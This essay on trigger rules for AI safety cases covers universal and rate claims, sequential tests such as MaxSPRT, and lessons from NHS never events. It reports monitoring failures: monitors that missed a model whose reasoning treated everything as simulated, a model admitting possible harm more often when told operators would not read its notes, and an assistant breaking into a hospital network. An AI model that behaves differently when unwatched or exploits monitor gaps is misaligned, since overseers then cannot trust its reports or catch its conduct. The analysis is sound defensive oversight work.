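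Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and staff notice nothing wrong. If the model can't hide misalignment and staff would have noticed it with 95% probability, her estimate falls to about 0.6%. If the model hides it well and staff would have noticed it with only 20% probability, her estimate falls only to about 8%. Discovering that the model can hide misalignment would therefore weaken the case that it is safe without showing that it is misaligned.

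None of the four incidents demonstrated strong covert capabilities. The models wrote down what they were doing, often at length, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. But Anthropic didn't notice the incidents for months, and it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Zvi makes the same objection to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice misbehaving models.

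Silence is also weak evidence if nobody was looking. The incidents showed that Anthropic had not been looking closely at tests run by outside partners, though they did not show that Claude can hide misbehaviour. Anthropic said in August that its monitoring had generally covered only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. Such gaps weaken the evidence from silence nearly as much as a model that hides its misbehaviour. If the assessor learns that staff had been watching only half the places where misbehaviour could occur, her estimate of their chance of noticing it drops from 95% to about 48%, and the silence lowers her suspicion only to 5.5%. Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring, but that doesn't make the earlier silence more informative.

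Some of the September findings bear more directly on the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when staff described a question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. The model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

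Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was knowingly dishonest, so by its definition this was not a covert capability at work. The definition predates these findings and was not written to exclude them. But the words "on purpose" make the claim too weak to support the argument. A monitor that accepts a false report fails just as completely whether the model is lying or sincerely mistaken. To conclude from a lack of reported incidents that little is wrong, Anthropic needs to know that someone would notice misbehaviour, whatever the model intended.

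### From "very low" to "low"

The top claim in the argument is a rating in words. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk very low, but higher than for previous models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of alignment risk in the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low" and, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

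Anthropic held that its claims probably still supported "very low" even after the incidents, but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. There is a good case for adopting a different rating from the one a developer says its argument supports, although doing so can look confused.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 10% if it is badly wrong. An assessor who sees a 0.5% chance that it is badly wrong should put the total chance of catastrophe at about 0.15%. Then she learns from the incidents that serious behaviour can go unnoticed for months, and she raises the chance that the argument is badly wrong to 5%. The total is now about 0.6%, four times as high, even though she can't identify a false premise and still expects the argument to be right. Zvi, who disputes several of Anthropic's claims, agrees that this sort of uncertainty would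 justify "low" even for someone who accepted all of them.

On a less generous reading, "the risk is very low" looks like a rate claim but has no limit λ₀, so there is no expected count for incidents to exceed. The harm is also on the scale of a global catastrophe. In February, Anthropic gave a 50% increase in the likelihood of one as an example of the effect it was worried about, and nobody can observe such an increase. Short of the catastrophe itself, field events can affect the rating only through the argument that supports it. In August, the rating changed while Anthropic still thought the argument probably held.

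Anthropic's own use of "very low" and "low" suggests that the boundary between them is unclear. In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still called it "very low". In June, it treated "low" as an error in a summary and corrected it to "very low" through a changelog. In August, it changed "very low" to "low" to report a real increase in risk. The rating for biological weapons also moved from "very low" to "low" in the August edition, after the gap in the filters that The Next Web described.

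The argument is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic treats the total risk as a sum that includes the risk of somebody deliberately engineering a misaligned model, which it rates "low". Zvi points out that the total therefore can't be rated below "low", whatever happens to the other parts. If the ratings mean the same thing throughout, the argument could never have supported "very low" for the total, and reaching "low" required no caution. Otherwise, readers need to know what each rating means in each place.

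The rating was open to revision. The April update has a section on observations that could change Anthropic's assessment, and in August the company raised the rating from "very low", a less flattering result. A developer who wanted to protect its verdict could have kept "very low" by pointing out that the incidents had happened in tests and caused limited harm. Raising the rating seems the right decision given the evidence available in August.

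But the claim can be indefinite even if the decision was prudent. If Anthropic had kept "very low", nobody outside the company could have shown that it was breaking its own rule, because no rule specified how many break-ins, or what kind, were compatible with that rating. The September findings raise the same problem. The August rating came before Anthropic published its conclusion that Mythos 5 had been reckless and before it disclosed the fourth incident. Someone who accepts both the rating and the later findings cannot work out whether the risk is still "low".

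## Trigger rules for each form of claim

A trigger rule specifies which observations will reopen the safety case, which Anthropic's "low" rating left unsettled. The developer should write the rule before release, because after an incident everyone can see which reading of the claim would still hold.

One confirmed event in scope is enough to defeat a universal claim. A developer who would rather wait for a third forbidden answer, in case the first was a fluke, should claim a rate instead, because a universal claim allows no failures.

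The trigger for a rate claim must compare the number of harms with the amount of exposure, such as the number of sessions. If every severe harm reopened claim (b), the case for an assistant exactly at the claimed limit would be reopened about 40 times in 400 million sessions, even though the claim was true. A fixed number of harms would not work as a trigger either, because ten harms would be well below the limit over 400 million sessions but far above it over 10 million.

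If the developer derived a rate from a list of causes, one harm or near miss from an unlisted cause also means the developer must review the derivation. The derivation assumes that the list is complete, which is a universal claim, so a single counterexample defeats it.

One demonstration defeats a capability-absence claim once investigators have attributed it to the model and checked that the model had no help beyond the stated resources. If the claim denies only repeatable success, the rule should state how many successes defeat it, such as two in 100 attempts. A demonstration by another company's model doesn't refute the claim, but it can be a good warning. The developer should say beforehand which other models count. A natural choice is any model that scored no higher on the same tests, because if one of those breaks into a hospital's network, low scores are no longer much reason to think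 the assistant can't.

Testing an uplift claim requires comparing success rates with and without the model. Field events can prompt a trial that makes this comparison, but they can seldom replace it. Suppose a developer claims that its model raises novices' chance of completing a laboratory task by at most 10 percentage points. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 20% succeed without the model. If 45% succeed with it, the 95% lower bound on the difference is about 14 points, which is above the claimed limit, so the claim fails. If 35% succeed with it, the estimated difference is 15 points, but the lower bound is only about 5. The trial then neither refutes nor supports the claim, and the rule should still reopen the case.

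| Form of claim | What to watch | Events that fire the rule | What to check first | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every case in scope, harmful or not | One | That it happened and was in scope | The claim, and any claim that relies on it |
| Rate | Harms and exposure, by version | A count that depends on exposure | Duplicates, clusters, changes in recording | The claim, and any claim that relies on it |
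| Rate derived from a list of causes | Causes of harms and near misses, as well as the count | One with an unlisted cause | That no listed cause covers it | The list and the figure derived from it |
| Capability-absence | Demonstrations by this model and comparable ones | One by this model; one by a comparable model is a warning | Which model did it, with what help | The claim, and others that rest on the same tests |
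| Uplift | Success with and without the model | None alone; a comparison that exceeds or can't exclude the limit | That the groups and tasks were alike | The claim, and the choice of safeguards based on it |

### Safety performance indicators

The nearest existing rule comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products. It requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric, a threshold and a claim in the safety case. The metric must be measured, not derived from theory. If a camera misses 1% of objects, that figure becomes an SPI only when the developer adds a threshold and ties the result to a claim, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors and where it drives.

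Koopman and Kane write that if the metric crosses the threshold, "the associated claim has been falsified". This is strictly true of a universal claim, whose threshold is zero failures. Applying it to a rate claim is a convention, because bad luck can push the metric over any threshold even when the claim is true. Popper adopted a similar convention when he decided to treat extreme improbabilities as ruled out.

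Koopman and Kane caution that an incident does not necessarily invalidate the safety case if the developer budgeted for, say, one incident of that type in every 100 million km. Someone has to check the whole fleet's history to see whether the incident is the budgeted one or part of a trend. The budget by itself is a poor threshold, because a fleet that has driven 100 million km and whose true rate is exactly as budgeted has a 63% chance of at least one incident and a 26% chance of two or more. The threshold has to be a count that grows with the distance driven.

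An SPI can also fail to notice a false claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that the inference runs one way:

SPI violated → claim false

A claim can be false while every SPI tied to it shows no violation, and a large safety case has too many claims for each to have its own SPI. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the SPIs. One monitor detects a system-level loss that occurs without an earlier violation of any lower-level SPI. Another detects when violations arrive faster than staff can analyse them, in which case Ratiu and colleagues recommend immediate contingency measures.

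### Never events

English hospitals have used a single-event rule since 2009. The National Health Service keeps a list of "never events", such as operating on the wrong side of the body or leaving a swab inside a patient. NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* (2018) defines them as wholly preventable, because strong protective barriers exist and every hospital should use them. One such barrier is a connector shaped so that nobody can attach a syringe to the wrong line.

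A single event of a listed type requires a full investigation, even if the patient was unhurt. This rule suits the form of the claim because a barrier that fails without causing harm has still failed. Moppett and Moppett (2015), in *Surgical caseload and the risk of surgical Never Events in England*, counted 742 surgical never events in three years, or 1 in 16,423 operations. These events caused severe harm in about 1 in 239,000 operations. A rule triggered only by severe harm would therefore have missed roughly 14 of every 15 never events.

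What does a never event show about the hospital? The definition rests on two assumptions:

(barrier strong ∧ barrier in place) → no never event

A never event shows that the barriers against it were not strong enough, that the hospital did not implement them, or both, so it does not by itself show that the hospital was at fault. The NHS took wrong tooth removal off the list of never events from April 2021. According to the current web page for NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework*, a review concluded that the barriers against it were not strong enough to prevent every case, partly because patients have different numbers of teeth in different places. Until then, the policy had classed a dentist's removal of the wrong tooth as wholly preventable.

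A never event also does not show that a hospital is worse than others. At the rate Moppett and Moppett found, an average hospital that performs 50,000 operations a year would have about three surgical never events a year on average, and a 95% chance of at least one. A hospital that performs 5,000 has a 26% chance. Regulators nevertheless used the raw number of never events to help judge hospitals, a use of the data that *How can Never Event data be used* (2021) called "mathematically invalid". The paper compared the counts with workload at 151 hospital trusts and found five with significantly high rates, but these were not the trusts with the most never events.

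An event that defeats one form of claim may not defeat another. A single retained swab refutes "this hospital never leaves swabs in patients", but refuting "this hospital leaves them no more often than average" requires counting retained swabs and operations and comparing the rate with the average. Even then, rates from different places may not be comparable. *Rates of Serious Surgical Errors in California and Plans to Prevent Recurrence* gives a rate of 1 in 200,000 operations, about a twelfth of the English figure, and the difference could come from safer surgery, a narrower list of errors counted or less reporting.

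### Checking every week

The one-off Poisson test assumes a single look at the data, but a developer watching a live product will look every week.

Suppose users hold a million sessions a week, and the assistant's true rate of harm is exactly the claimed 1 in 10 million. Each week the developer tests the total number of harms since release at the 5% level. Over a year, the chance that at least one of the 52 tests rejects the true claim is about 15%. This is lower than for 52 independent tests, because each total includes the previous one, but the chance of a false alarm keeps rising toward 100% as the developer keeps testing.

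In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for people who check as they go, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two rates instead of testing one. Let the first be the claimed limit and the second three times the limit. If n harms have occurred where the limit would lead one to expect m, the record is more likely at the tripled rate by a factor of

3^n × e^(−2m)

The logarithm of this ratio is n ln 3 − 2m, where n is the number of harms observed and m is the number the limit would allow over the same sessions. Each observed harm raises the logarithm by about 1.1, and it falls by 2 over every run of sessions long enough for the limit to allow one harm.

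The developer also chooses two error rates. Let α = 0.05 be the chance of a false alarm at the claimed limit, and β = 0.10 the chance of missing a tripled rate. The alarm sounds when

n ln 3 − 2m ≥ ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 18 = 2.89

that is, when the record is 18 times as likely at the tripled rate as at the limit. If the true rate is at the limit, the ratio has at most a 1 in 18 chance of ever reaching 18, however often the developer looks, so the chance of a false alarm stays close to 5%.

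After 500,000 sessions, m is 0.05 and the weekly test needs three harms to reject the claim. After 10 million, m is 1 and it needs five. A one-off test needs only one harm at m = 0.05 and four at m = 1. The weekly test needs more because each check uses up some of the 5% allowed chance of a false alarm.

Wald's test also has a lower boundary, at ln(β/(1 − α)), or −2.25. If n ln 3 − 2m falls to this value, the test stops and favours the claimed limit over the tripled rate. With no harms, this takes about 11.3 million sessions. This result does not support (b), since the true rate could still be double the limit. By the rule of three, the developer needs 30 million sessions without harm to support (b). Monitoring also can't end after 11 million sessions, because the product will change. The developer has to restart the test, and each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

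### How vaccine surveillance chose its test

American health agencies faced the problem of repeated looks when they began monitoring new vaccines weekly. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health plans with over nine million members at any time. Researchers can link each vaccination to later diagnoses, so they know both how many people had the vaccine and how many fell ill. An older system that collects voluntary reports doesn't provide the number of people vaccinated.

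The researchers first used Wald's test, which required them to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to look for. If a vaccine raised the risk of an illness by 20%, a test designed to detect a 20% increase could raise an alarm, while one designed to detect a doubling could find no problem in the same data. The second test could miss the increase because 20% is closer to no increase than to a doubling.

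The assistant's developer could make this mistake by testing the limit against a rate three times as high. Suppose the assistant causes 15 severe harms in 100 million sessions, and the limit allows ten. This record is about 34 times as likely at the limit as at triple the limit, so Wald's test would clear the assistant. But the record is about three times as likely at 1.5 times the limit as at the limit.

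Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the project, solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Instead of a rate chosen in advance, it uses whichever rate above the limit best fits the data. For a count of harms, the logarithm of the ratio is then

n ln(n/m) − (n − m)

when n is greater than m, and zero otherwise. Taking the best-fitting rate at every look gives chance more room to produce a high ratio, so the analyst has to calculate a suitable critical value before surveillance begins. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, that value depends on the chosen false-alarm rate, the number of looks and the expected amount of data. For the assistant, a critical value of 3.5 keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 5% over 100 million sessions.

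| Sessions | Expected harms at the limit (m) | Harms needed, one-off test | Harms needed, Wald's test against a tripled rate | Harms needed, MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 million | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 million | 6 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| 100 million | 10 | 16 | 21 | 20 |

MaxSPRT triggers sooner than Wald's test when harms are very frequent early on, because two harms in 500,000 sessions fit a rate far above triple the limit. A single harm can trigger it only if it occurs within about the first 110,000 sessions.

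MaxSPRT has done well in practice. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on six years of records from about eight million insured people. The method detected the known risks of four drugs out of five and raised no alarm over two harmless ones. It was also used to monitor a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Children who had the combined vaccine had about twice as many seizures as those who had the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection. Further analyses confirmed the difference, and the authorities changed their advice.

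Surveillance can also help keep a product in use despite alarming case reports. Soon after a meningitis vaccine came into use in 2005, doctors reported several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in people who had received it. The Datalink's weekly counts showed no increase, and vaccination continued while researchers planned a larger study.

Some of the project's difficulties would be worse for AI developers. In an early test, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what the researchers expected, because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years. An AI developer that improves its monitoring after release will see its recorded harm rate rise in the same way. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* identifies another weakness: these methods generally assume that data from earlier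 looks will not change. If police discover in June that an April break-in was linked to the assistant, the April total that passed the test was too low.

### Suspicion and confirmation

A trigger rule should have two stages. A suspected event starts a review and puts interim limits on the system, and a confirmed event withdraws the claim. The interim limits reduce people's exposure while investigators take the time they need to confirm the event. Withdrawal waits for confirmation because otherwise someone could take down a product with a forged log.

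The case for this comes from the costs. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L when the report is true, it is worth taking when the probability p that the report is true satisfies

p × L > C

Suppose that leaving a real fault open during an investigation causes a loss of 20 units. If switching off one feature loses 1 unit, it is worth doing when the probability that the fault is real is above 5%. If taking the whole product offline loses 15 units, that probability must be above 75%. A developer that used the same threshold for both actions would either overreact to weak reports or ignore them.

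NHS England also requires staff to label an incident as a never event even when they are unsure that it is one. They can amend the record later if they explain the change and say who authorised it. This rule seems to cause few false alarms. According to the provisional counts on NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* page, hospitals reported 416 never events for the year to March 2026, and only 13 did not appear to fit the definition.

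A rate claim comes under suspicion when a statistical alarm goes off. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* ran the sequential test MaxSPRT every month and followed any signal with sensitivity analyses, which check whether a result holds under different assumptions. After an alarm, an AI developer would look for duplicate reports, harms copied from one user to another, and sessions missing from the total.

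OpenAI recently acted on a suspected capability. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the company's threshold for critical cyber capability, along with the break-in at Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and waiting for confirmation would have meant training the model further.

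A computer can impose the first-stage limits when the observation is simple enough. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI now trains models in environments without internet access, and that the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Under this rule, a single detection defeats the same universal claim that was false for months in Anthropic's tests, and if the detection is mistaken, OpenAI loses some computing time.

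The European Union's code of practice for AI models also has lighter and heavier stages of assessment. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign up assess risk continuously, taking serious incidents into account. Their findings can lead them to broaden or deepen the assessment, or to repeat the full one they made before release. The chapter leaves more to the developer's judgement than a trigger rule would, because it sets no numerical threshold at which incidents force a new assessment.

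With two stages, a developer can stay in the first one indefinitely, so the review needs a deadline and a default if nobody has settled the matter by then. Since the developer has the burden of showing that the system is safe, the default should be to mark the claim as unsupported. If the hospital wiped its server before anyone copied the logs, investigators may never learn whether the assistant found the flaw unaided. After the deadline, the developer could no longer rely on claim (c), even though it had not been refuted.

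The limits should also not be lifted just because time has passed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If an incident has stopped a run, that would mean reopening the safety case by revising its argument before restarting.

### What the rules reward

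The most serious objection to single-event rules is that they give developers an obvious reason to write claims that no event can defeat, or to avoid finding out about events that defeat their claims. The NHS's experience gives this objection some support. Commissioners of hospital care could once impose financial penalties for never events, but NHS England removed that option in 2018 after hearing that it reinforced a culture of blame. Removing the penalties does not seem to have been enough. NHS England's *Never Events framework* reports that only 8% of respondents to a 2024 consultation thought the system effective, and that the name itself encouraged blame. The NHS is now looking for a replacement that doesn't require every listed event to be wholly preventable.

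Developers benefit from weak monitoring under a single-event rule. Suppose two developers' assistants each answer five forbidden requests a year, and one developer notices 80% of such failures while the other notices 10%. The first will almost certainly lose its claim. The second has a 59% chance of noticing none that year, and its safety case will look better.

The remedy is to make monitoring a claim too, with its own trigger. A developer can claim that its monitors catch at least 90% of forbidden answers, and an outside tester can plant 50 such answers in the traffic without telling the developer where. If the monitors miss ten or more, the claim fails, because monitors that catch 90% would miss that many only about 2% of the time. The developer who notices one failure in ten would miss about 45, so its clean year would be very weak evidence. This test reduces the developer's incentive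 not to look but doesn't remove it, because planted failures have to resemble real ones and a tester can plant only the kinds that someone has thought of.

The rules should also distinguish failures that a developer reports from those that an outsider uncovers. NHS England calls a failure to report a never event unacceptable and has it investigated separately. The EU's code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. When a claim is defeated, the developer should have to repair the argument, but any punishment is better reserved for concealment.

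Vague claims are easier to deal with. Under Koopman and Kane's definition, a metric without a threshold is not a safety performance indicator (SPI). Reviewers can apply the same standard to claims and give no weight to a claim whose author can't name an observation that would defeat it. A developer then gains nothing by writing "the assistant generally refuses", because that claim can't support a release.

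Developers may also shrink the list of events that count. The removal of wrong tooth extraction from the English never events list passes the tests for honest narrowing, because the reason for it applies to every patient rather than to one embarrassing case, anyone can tell whether an error involves a tooth, and dentists must still report the error as an ordinary incident. NHS England also forbids hospitals to downgrade past never events when a definition changes. Lists can also grow too long. *Developing a preliminary 'never event' list for general practice using consensus-building methods* notes that the English list grew from eight types of event to 25, which might dilute attention to the rare, serious ones.

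Rate rules trigger only after people have been hurt. If the assistant's true rate is three times the limit, Wald's test will take roughly 20 million sessions on average to trigger, and the assistant will have caused about six severe harms by then. No statistical method can avoid this entirely, because a few harms would also occur if the claim were true. But a developer can act before the evidence against the claim reaches 18 to 1.

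One way is to lower the threshold for the first stage. If a review starts when the record is five times as likely at the tripled rate as at the claimed rate, two harms trigger it at m = 0.05 and four at m = 1. The chance of a needless review rises to as much as 20%, which is acceptable when a review takes a few weeks of staff time.

Another option is to count something that happens before the harm. Ratiu and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as a car's fail-safe activating unexpectedly, and UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. If 1 forbidden answer in 100 leads to severe harm, a limit of 1 severe harm in 10 million sessions corresponds to 1 forbidden answer in 100,000 sessions, which the developer can test with a hundredth as many sessions. But if attackers become better at using the assistant's answers, more than 1 in 100 will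 lead to severe harm, and the harms will rise while the leading indicator stays the same. For this reason, UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing the two kinds of indicator and correcting the leading one when its predictions fail.

Some defeaters will not fit any rule written in advance. Gohar and colleagues criticise existing continuous-monitoring systems because they need predefined triggers and cannot handle a change of context, such as a drone that starts flying over cities. They want engineers to record, for every defeater, the event that revealed it, the version concerned, and what should prompt a reassessment. A developer should also review the whole case at fixed intervals, even if no trigger has fired, and treat any serious harm that the case did not predict as a trigger.

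### The assistant's rules

The assistant's developer could write its rules on one page. For (a), a report that the assistant answered a listed request starts a review, and staff block similar requests while they check. If the log is genuine and the request was on the list, the developer withdraws (a). For (b), the developer runs MaxSPRT on each version separately every week, with a critical value of 3.5. For (c), a report that the assistant broke into a real system unaided starts a review, as does a break-in by any model that scored no higher than the assistant on the same practice programs. The developer withdraws (c) if the assistant's break-in is confirmed.

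The decomposition needs a rule as well: one severe harm that none of the three claims covers reopens it.

When the hospital reports the intrusion, users have held 60 million sessions. Suspicion is enough to trigger the rules for (a) and (c) at once. The developer widens its filter and stops the assistant from sending commands to outside servers, which annoys some honest programmers. The count for (b) rises from zero to one, but its rule triggers only at 14, so (b) stands.

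By the third day, staff have matched the chat to the program on the hospital's server. The intruder had named the hospital, so the request was on the list, and this defeats (a). If he had written "my own server", the developer would have had to re-examine the decomposition.

Claim (c) takes longer to resolve. After three weeks, investigators establish that the assistant found the login page flaw on its own, using a toolkit that kept notes between attempts and was within the stated resources. The developer therefore withdraws (c) and reopens every other claim that rested on tests with the simpler toolkit. The top claim is now unsupported for two reasons, although (b) still holds. The developer can keep the ban on outside commands and build a new argument around it, but it can't use the old argument to justify lifting the ban.
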